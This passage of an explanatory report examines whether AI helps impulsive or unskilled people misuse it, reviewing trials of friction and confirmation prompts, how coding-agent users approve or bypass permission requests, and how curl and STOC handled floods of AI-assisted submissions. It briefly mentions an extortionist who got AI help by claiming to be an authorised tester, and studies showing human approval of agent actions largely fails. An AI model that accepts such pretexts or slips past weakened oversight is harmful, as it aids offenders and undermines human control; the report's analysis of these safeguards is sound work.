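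A handful of cases can't show whether more people without hacking skills are attempting computer crime. Police and AI companies count only the attacks they notice, so their records will not include a beginner who asks an agent to break into an ex-partner's account, fails and gives up. Investigators would need to know how many people tried, what share had no earlier history of hacking and how quickly they went from the idea to the attempt. AI companies' conversation logs could provide some of this information. Until the companies publish such figures, the 200-fold growth in the opening illustration remains hypothetical.

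These cases may also soon be out of date. The Japanese boys used a chatbot but still had to find the weakness in each system themselves. An agent that could find the weaknesses itself would let classmates who have never programmed pull the same prank, and some of them will be impulsive.

### Novices in trials

Novice-uplift trials test whether AI helps untrained people do something that normally requires training. Researchers recruit beginners and randomly give some of them an AI model, while the rest have only ordinary internet search. Everyone then attempts the same task. For computer crime, the task might be to find security flaws in a practice system. Uplift is the difference in success rates between the two groups.

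How much people know about computers is separate from how much they deliberate. The North Korean workers were patient novices, while the boy who attacked Bandai Channel had years of practice and nothing obvious to gain. The Dutch survey also linked knowledge and low self-control to different offences. If a trial found that AI helped novices a lot, it would therefore show that AI can replace skill, but not that impulsive people gain most.

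The usual trial design could even hide what changes for impatient people. Participants have agreed to attempt the task, and payment or a supervised session gives them a reason to finish. An agent helps impatient people mainly by finishing the task before they can give up, so a trial in which nobody gives up can't detect that benefit. If researchers kept everyone in the opening illustration studying for the full year, for example, the impatient learners would look just like the patient ones.

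Such a trial would be much more informative if researchers measured self-control at the start, let people leave at any time without losing money, and recorded who left and when. They could then calculate what share of each group kept going and what share of those people succeeded. If AI mostly raised persistence among people with low self-control and the success rate among everyone else, both of the main rival answers would be partly right. The trial would also need to be large enough to compare the groups.

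### Bans, identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these operations, in one case before any harm was done. In October 2024, suspected North Korean hackers opened four accounts. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a request. But their campaign continued without Claude and has since claimed more than 140 victims. A patient group can switch to another company's model, or download one and run it privately, where there is no account to ban.

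The Bandai Channel case suggests that whether impatient people give up sooner than others depends on how long it takes to get around a block. When the company blocked the boy's access to its server, he changed his internet address and carried on, about 30 times. Each change presumably took him very little time. A banned user who can open a new account with another email address is in much the same position, so a ban should work better if it applies to the person rather than the account.

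Identity checks would make that possible. They would also slow down someone acting on a whim and attach a name to the request. But they will mostly stop people who don't already have a false identity, and impatient offenders sometimes pose as someone else. Police had arrested the Osaka student in an earlier case for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with another person's credit card, and the boys in the Rakuten case had bought other people's login details in bulk. The North Korean workers start by inventing an identity.

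Age checks might do more, because the Japanese suspects were so young. A company that knows a user is 15 can limit what its model will help with or involve a parent. In the Dutch survey, students whose parents set and enforced more rules were less likely to break into systems by technical means, with odds about a quarter lower for each point on the scale. These rules had no clear link with misusing access, the type of offence that was linked to low self-control.

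Warnings might help at that later stage. Lee and Holt describe an experiment in which some of the computers that hackers broke into displayed a warning banner. The intruders didn't leave immediately, but they stayed for less time than on computers without the banner.

Vetted access is stricter than any of these. A company reserves its models' most powerful hacking abilities for approved users, such as security professionals. Users must apply, give reasons and wait, somewhat as they would for a handgun permit. The extortionist needed only a few lines of text to claim to be an authorised tester, but under vetted access an employer or client would have had to confirm the claim. An angry or bored user is unlikely to apply, and even less likely to still want the attack when approval comes.

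Vetting would screen out impatient offenders much more than patient ones, because a state-backed group can set up a plausible company and wait for approval. It would also turn away honest beginners, since a student learning computer security alone at home has no employer to vouch for them. Many of these beginners are the patient learners whom the old skill barrier let through.

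## Pauses and confirmation prompts in AI products

Vetted access slows people down once, before they can use a tool. Most AI products that slow their users do it with smaller delays, such as a second click, a wait of a few seconds or a request to approve an agent's next step. Researchers have tested several of these designs in controlled experiments, mostly with chatbots.

### What a pause is for

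In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Chen and Schmidt use "positive friction" for obstacles that help the person they slow down. They distinguish four purposes, based on whether an obstacle holds back an action or prompts one, and whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up new possibilities.

| Purpose | Problem it addresses | Example |
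|---|---|---|
| Self-control | People give in to something they will regret | A waiting period |
| Interrupting autopilot | People act from habit without noticing | A dialog box before a program closes |
| Prompting action | People neglect something useful | Tesla's Autosteer, which requires hands on the wheel |
| Exploration | People take the quickest route and miss something better | Slow checkout lanes for shoppers who want to chat |

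The difference between self-control and autopilot matters most for impulsive users. Someone resigning in anger knows what they want, so they may quickly answer yes to "are you sure?" Someone approving an agent's fiftieth request of the day has no strong preference, so an unusual prompt might make them check what they're approving. Chen and Schmidt blur this difference by listing ChatGPT's reminder to check its answers under self-control, since people usually skip the checking out of habit rather than temptation. Their model is a way to classify designs, not a test of whether they work.

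Confirmation prompts and tasks that users must do before getting AI help mainly stop people from acting without thinking. A delay can support self-control if it lasts long enough for a feeling to pass. An agent that waits before acting, or that can undo its actions, can also support self-control. Nearly all of the trials test whether people rely on a chatbot without thinking.

### An extra click or a short wait

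In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's answer. About half of them saw a second button in any topic where they had outscored the model on a five-question quiz. Its message compared their estimated score with the model's and asked whether they really wanted to see the answer.

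The group with the second button looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody saw the second button because nobody had outscored the model. Collins and colleagues suggest that the messages lowered people's opinion of the model in general or raised their confidence in themselves, though neither change would have been justified in biology.

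The second button combined an obstacle with information, so the trial can't separate their effects. The drop in biology, where there was no extra click to avoid, suggests that the information mattered. The information was also unreliable. Someone who can answer half of the questions in a topic has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, and the message would then overstate their ability.

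In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested waiting without any such message. They had 240 people do tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer. The length of the wait had no clear effect on how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five said they had used it productively, for instance to plan their next question.

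Another 43 thought the AI was deliberating. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers 6.1 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, while people who waited 2 seconds rated them 5.8, although the same model wrote them all. A short delay may therefore make people think better of an answer without making them check it. It also does little for self-control, because anger rarely fades in 20 seconds. Handgun waiting periods, which are meant to give anger time to fade, last for days.

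### Thinking before the answer appears

A wait may be more useful when people have a problem to work on in the meantime. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time.

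In one trial, some designs showed the AI's advice immediately, with an explanation. Three others encouraged people to think first by hiding the advice until they asked for it, making them decide before they saw it, or making them wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the think-first designs and 49% for people with no AI. The think-first designs therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in accuracy. The three did not differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

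Averaged over all questions, however, the think-first designs did no better than the others (57% against 56%). These averages imply that the designs made people roughly 5 percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. By this rough estimate, making people think first could lower their overall accuracy if the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time, because the loss on right advice would then outweigh the 19-point gain on wrong advice.

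Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited. They used a questionnaire to split participants into two halves by need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, which Shaw and Nave also measured. They concluded that the designs mostly helped the half who enjoyed thinking more. If that is right, the people who enjoy thinking less benefit least from this kind of friction, even though they need it most.

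| Right answers when the AI was wrong | Advice immediately | Think first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove: people who enjoy thinking more | 8% | 29% | 21 points |
| Ingredient to remove: people who enjoy it less | 9% | 26% | 17 points |
| Both ingredients: people who enjoy thinking more | 2% | 11% | 9 points |
| Both ingredients: people who enjoy it less | 3% | 6% | 3 points |

These results support the conclusion only weakly. Both halves improved almost equally at picking out the ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, the gain was statistically significant only among people who enjoy thinking, but that doesn't mean the two gains differed significantly. They differed by 6 points, give or take about 8, judging by the published standard errors.

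The half of participants who enjoy thinking also liked the think-first designs less than the other designs, while the other half had no clear preference. In *Drag or Traction*, a much smaller study, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) infer instead that people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. Six designers used an AI tool that hid every second word, showed its text slowly or described ideas in metaphors. One designer, who had pasted the tool's ideas unchanged when there was no friction, rejected all three versions. With six participants, this inference is only a hypothesis, and the larger trial doesn't support it.

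### Effort or mere waiting

Designs that make people work before they get help also make them wait, so it is hard to tell which matters. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a design called Engage-to-Unlock. In their experiment, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Then, without AI, they judged eight passages on the same topic, four of which contained errors.

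Under Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot at first only coached the writer. It would write text on request once the person's own draft contained a position and an argument for it. A comparison group had the same chatbot, but its writing function unlocked on a timer, however little the person had written. Each person's timer matched the time an Engage-to-Unlock participant had taken to unlock the function. Other groups had a standard chatbot from the start or no AI.

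| | Standard chatbot | Unlocked by timer | Unlocked by effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

The timer reduced copying as much as the effort requirement did. The requirement seems to have led people to send more prompts and to judge the passages about three minutes faster, but not to find more errors. The chatbot coached both groups from the start, though, so neither group just sat and waited.

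The comparison between effort and waiting also has flaws. Su and colleagues recruited the timer group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and because of a fault, 14 of its 94 members never got the writing function they were due. Of the 60 who got it during the writing task, 16 had not yet written a word, which suggests that some people won't use the time a delay gives them to think.

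People can also fake required effort, and users who least want to think have the most reason to do so. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, 24 people wrote short paragraphs with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words. To reach that minimum, one participant added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers.

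All six chatbots made people feel that the writing was more their own than an ordinary chatbot did. Most also helped them remember it, especially one that replied only with questions, but one that made users draft their own answer first did not improve recall. On average, people took longer with each of the six than when they wrote without AI, so the tools no longer saved time.

### Approving an agent's actions

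When agents pause, it is usually to ask for permission, for instance to run a command or read a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users handle these requests. New users approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%, The Decoder reports. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

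It is hard to tell from this whether experienced users are careless. One user might turn off approvals after hundreds of good sessions and watch the agent's work instead, while another turns them off because they are annoying, and their usage records would look the same. More interruptions don't prove that people are watching closely either, because users who approve each step can refuse an action and so seldom need to interrupt the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (republished by The Greek Courier, 2026) interprets the gradual change as growing trust, but adds that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some people may be adjusting the settings to their taste. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than other users from the start.

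*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of coding agents in real use, found that people objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when the agent wrote all of the code, so they weren't passive. Yet code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code. The projects may have differed, but people can evidently object often and still miss less visible problems such as security flaws.

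The same person can be careful about one thing and careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than the rest. Knowing about problems may not have made them careless, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The sample isn't representative, but the results are a reason not to divide users into a careful group and a careless one.

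Habituation is one reason careful people gradually stop paying attention to a prompt that appears often and almost never matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the agent. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

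Habituation during the session can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers missed 83% of the commands near the start. They may have been already habituated when they arrived, failed to understand the command, or cared little about code that wasn't theirs. The people who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic used these results to justify making an automated check the default, which reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check would have allowed, so their approval added almost no protection.

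### Fifty requests a day

Imagine an agent that asks its user for permission 50 times a day, with one request in 500 harmful. The user sees a harmful request about once every ten working days. The chance that a five-day week contains none is

$$\left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{250} \approx 61\%.$$

In most weeks, someone who reads every request finds that they didn't need to. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests, so the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code is not in itself a sign of carelessness. The experiment with dangerous commands is much better evidence of whether reviewers are careless.

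The agent could instead ask only before steps that nobody can undo. In this hypothetical example, those steps make up one in 50 requests and include eight in ten of the harmful ones. The table covers 100 working days and allows 30 seconds to read each request properly.

| | Confirm every step | Confirm only irreversible steps |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the user sees | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests among them | 10 | 8 |
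| Share that are harmful | 1 in 500 | About 1 in 12 |
| Time to read them all | 42 hours | 50 minutes |
| Harmful steps that go ahead unseen | None | 2, which the user can undo |

A careful user saves about 41 hours and gives up very little. The safety benefit for a careless user is less certain. At the testers' average rate of 13.6%, somebody who confirms every step would stop about one of the eight irreversible harms. If rarer requests kept that person only as alert as the testers were early on, the rate would be 17%, and they would still stop only one or two.

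For a bigger improvement, people would have to start reading the prompts because doing so now takes half a minute a day and regularly finds something. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, which hints that people might read more carefully. But people often have a view on a plan, so a rejection may just mean that they want a different one.

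Asking for confirmation less often also depends on the agent correctly distinguishing reversible steps, such as overwriting a backed-up file, from irreversible ones, such as publishing a customer list. Even a reversible step does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

### Pausing the person instead of the agent

Permission requests exist mainly to stop an agent from doing something its user didn't want. They do little for the furious employee from the earlier example, who wanted the resignation letter sent. An automated check designed to catch the agent's mistakes may also let the letter through.

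Delayed execution suits this case better. The agent could write the letter immediately, hold it until morning, and then either ask again or send it unless the employee had cancelled it. Asking again is safer for a temptation, as with the gun buyer who has to return to the shop. For a useful chore, such as changing insurer, the agent should go ahead unless the user objects, because a second request for approval would bring back some of the hassle that made the user put it off. None of the trials tested either version, and an agent would often have to guess whether a request was a temptation or a useful chore.

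A fixed delay also holds up people who have already thought carefully. Somebody who has planned for months to resign gains nothing from waiting another night, and some requests are urgent. To limit unnecessary delays, Buçinca and colleagues suggest slowing people down only in the few cases where a pause is likely to improve the decision. An agent could, for example, delay messages sent late at night, though this would also hold up a night-shift worker's routine email.

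Some pauses are much harder for disabled users than for other people. One of the six awkward chatbots showed its answer only while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys, which takes both hands. Another hid its text again after 15 seconds, which is a problem for anyone who reads slowly. Even an ordinary confirmation box is more work for someone who controls a computer by voice or with a single switch, and that person may have the most to gain from an agent. A delay that requires no extra action is fairer, provided the user can skip it when something is urgent.

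Users who dislike a pause can also switch to another product. Su and colleagues blocked copying from other windows, so participants couldn't easily paste in text from another chatbot, which they could have done at home. Claude Code users can avoid confirmation prompts without switching products. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

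Kocaballi and colleagues recommend giving people a way out of friction, because people abandon tools when they can't escape it. But if the exit takes one click, someone acting on impulse can easily take it. Some people want limits, though. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, in more than half of the answers they asked for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

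Pauses that people set for themselves avoid some of this conflict. Someone could tell their agent, while calm, to hold any message to a former partner until the next day. The rule would work best if the user could tighten it immediately but had to wait a day to loosen it. Otherwise they could cancel it in the mood it was meant to guard against. Like a spending cap, such a rule helps only people who foresee the problem.

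Most rules that Claude Code users write seem to remove pauses. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. But what developers choose when they are tired of approving routine commands is weak evidence of what people would choose if they kept sending messages they regretted.

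## Projects and conferences that made submitting harder again

The people who receive an agent's work can also slow its users down, whether or not the users want a pause. The courts have tried this, as have the developers of curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

### Paying for security flaws

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find security flaws in software and report them privately, so developers can fix them before criminals use them. The software curl runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions, and it had offered a bounty since April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform for such reports. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

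The bounty paid only for real flaws, and even a false report used to take some work to write, so there was little reason to send a guess. AI made such reports quick to write. By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). At those odds, the average report was worth about $57 to its sender (0.05 × $1,150). Few people would work two days for that, but a few minutes with a chatbot might seem worthwhile.

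Each report typically took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team half an hour each, and sometimes up to three hours. With 20 reports for every genuine flaw, the team spent at least 30 hours per flaw reading reports. Stenberg classed only about a fifth of the reports as "AI slop", though he suspected AI in others, so ordinary human error probably caused some of the waste.

Milder measures had not solved the problem. In May 2025, Stenberg began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI, and banning anyone who sent slop (Willison, 2025). But a banned user could open a new account the following week.

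The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the money for tempting people to make up problems in bad faith. Yet Stenberg had written the previous summer that many senders seemed to believe they were helping, and he warned that ending the reward would not necessarily stop them.

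### More reports without a reward

Reports fell in February, but curl had moved its reporting to the code-sharing site GitHub at the same time, so Stenberg could not say which change was responsible (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

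When someone asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer suggests that the improvement didn't come from careless people leaving when the bounty ended. The volume of reports rose, so people will send plenty without payment. Ending the bounty may still have had an effect, because there might have been even more reports with money on offer.

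By October, AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, and invented flaws had almost disappeared (Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*). Producing a working demonstration of a flaw, which used to be difficult, now takes "just a prompt or two". This is some of the best evidence that AI can make up for its users' lack of care, because the reports improved without anyone screening the people who sent them. However, nobody knows whether the same people sent the earlier and later reports.

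AI is still poor at judging which flaws matter. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that a scanning service from Anthropic sent to curl in November. The curl team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg writes elsewhere that human reporters also struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

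Skilled people can do that sorting before they send anything. The security company Aisle pairs its AI tools with experienced engineers. According to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), it has found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. Stenberg doesn't say how many of Aisle's reports were rejected, so Aisle's accuracy can't be compared with the scanner's.

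Better reports did not reduce the team's workload, because a plausible report takes longer to assess than obvious nonsense. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each issue takes hours to days of work. His slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of an engineer's time on each finding came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The effort of finding flaws had usefully limited the number of reports, and losing that limit caused trouble even when the reports were good.

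In July 2026 the team stopped accepting reports for a month. It feared a flood when it reopened, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them genuine, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* (August 8, 2026). That is close to the normal rate, so most reporters had apparently not saved up their findings, just as handgun sales didn't rebound after the delays. But some reporters may have sent their reports before the break or gone to other projects, and in October about ten reports a day arrived for several days in a row.

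Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) presents this as a way to share the work, not to deter anyone. It seems to have helped, because volunteers looking for something to fix can now see the reports. AI has also helped useful newcomers take part. *Daniel's week* (December 5, 2026) says that 2026 has brought more first-time code authors than any previous year, and that many of them rely on AI for help and confidence.

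In *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), Stenberg writes that he suspects some contributors to curl don't understand the changes their agents produced. curl now lets each person have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. Someone who finishes one can submit another, so the limit restrains people who start many changes more than people who finish them.

### STOC's rules and its 1,665 papers

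In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 99-member programme committee says AI now lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding them. It expected more papers than it could discuss properly, more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. Theorists used to hold back weaker work because they knew the conference's standards, but the committee did not expect newcomers to do the same.

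STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions. Authors must be human and named, and every submission is public. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

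The rules didn't prevent STOC submissions from doubling. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the list for 2027 had 1,665 in early November, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect.

Whether these measures reduced submissions to STOC depends on how many papers it would have received without them. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%, which would have given STOC about 1,200 or 1,330 papers. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grew from 20,000 to 60,000, and the same growth would have given STOC 2,400. STOC received 31% fewer papers than it would have with ICLR's growth, but at least 25% more than with SODA's or ITCS's. Neither comparison is fair, because ICLR is in a different field, and AI improved quickly between the time SODA and ITCS counted their submissions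 and STOC's deadline.

The total is also weak evidence of any individual rule's effect. The videos were due on 16 November, two weeks after the papers, so the list may include papers whose authors never sent one. Some people may have stayed away because they knew a video would be required, but they don't appear on any list. A thousand newcomers with one paper each would double the total without any of them coming near the limit of five. One author appears on five consecutive entries, the maximum, but the list doesn't show whether that person had a sixth paper ready.

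Since the authors' names are public, researchers could check how many had submitted to STOC or similar conferences before, to separate new authors from established ones who now write more. That wouldn't show how carefully anyone had worked, and an expert who uses AI to solve three problems in a year may understand all three.

### Comparing the barriers

curl and STOC have between them used or considered five kinds of barrier. An agent gets past some of them much more easily than others.

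| Barrier | Can an agent do the work? | Whom it screens out | What it selects for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | There is no extra work to do | People who came for the money, including some professionals | Money, since those who remain can afford to work unpaid or have an employer |
| Quota | It can fill the quota, and exceed it if new accounts are easy to open | Prolific people, careful or not | Very little, except that people at the limit must choose |
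| Fee or deposit | Yes, if it can make payments | Poor people, and those unsure of their claim | Money and confidence |
| Reputation at stake | It can write the work but can't take the blame | People with a good name to lose, or newcomers if the rules demand a record | Standing |
| Proof of understanding | It can answer written questions, but only prepare someone for a talk | People who can't explain the work, and some who explain it badly | Thought, or at least knowledge |

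curl considered a deposit that reporters would get back if their report was sound. Stenberg thought it would slow people down but seem hostile in an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the payments. To see whom it would deter, suppose a report has a chance *q* of earning the reward *R*, and the sender pays a deposit *D* now. A present-biased sender multiplies later payments by β, as in the earlier model, so sending the report is worthwhile if

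$$\beta q (R + D) > D.$$

With curl's average reward of $1,150 and a 5% chance of success, a careful sender (β = 1) won't submit if the deposit exceeds about $60, and an impulsive one (β = 0.5) won't if it exceeds about $30. Deposits therefore have an advantage over fines, which impulsive people discount because they come later. But these limits depend on senders knowing their odds. If a chatbot has convinced the impulsive sender that the report has a 50% chance, they will pay up to about $380. Now that curl offers no reward, even an expert could at best get the deposit back.

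A quota doesn't stop someone from making a single rash submission. It works best against people who let an agent submit as much as it can, provided they can't use multiple identities. STOC can enforce its limit because authors give their real names, but senior researchers who work with many students may also reach it. They could then choose their best five papers a little more carefully.

The threat of losing reputation mostly restrains people who already have one. HackerOne lowers a user's score for bad reports, which Stenberg considers a mild threat to experienced users and pointless against new ones. Signing a STOC paper is also riskier for a well-known professor than for an unknown author, who might gain a lot from a success and lose almost nothing from a failure. Requiring a track record would stop newcomers with little to lose, but it would also shut out honest beginners. FAccT, a conference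 on fairness in computing, has a milder barrier. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors without an institution may wait a couple of weeks for approval in the submission system it uses. Any such delay is unrelated to how long they have thought about their paper.

Asking people to explain their work comes closest to testing whether they thought about it, but written explanations no longer test this well. In 2025 Stenberg told people who admitted using AI to expect follow-up questions, but an agent could now answer those. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to write briefly in their own voice, mainly for the readers' sake.

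A video is harder to delegate. Someone who has an agent write a paper in an evening must still learn enough to talk about it for 20 minutes, and may discover along the way that it isn't worth presenting. Their enthusiasm may also fade in the two weeks before the video is due. An author who learns the material with an agent's coaching still meets the committee's aim.

The test is unfair in its own way, because an impatient expert can pass it without preparation, while a careful author who stammers or speaks little English may do badly, though STOC allows authors to request exceptions. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each committee member, and the instructions don't require reviewers to watch any. A careless author with a convincing paper might therefore record a vague talk that nobody sees until the conference.
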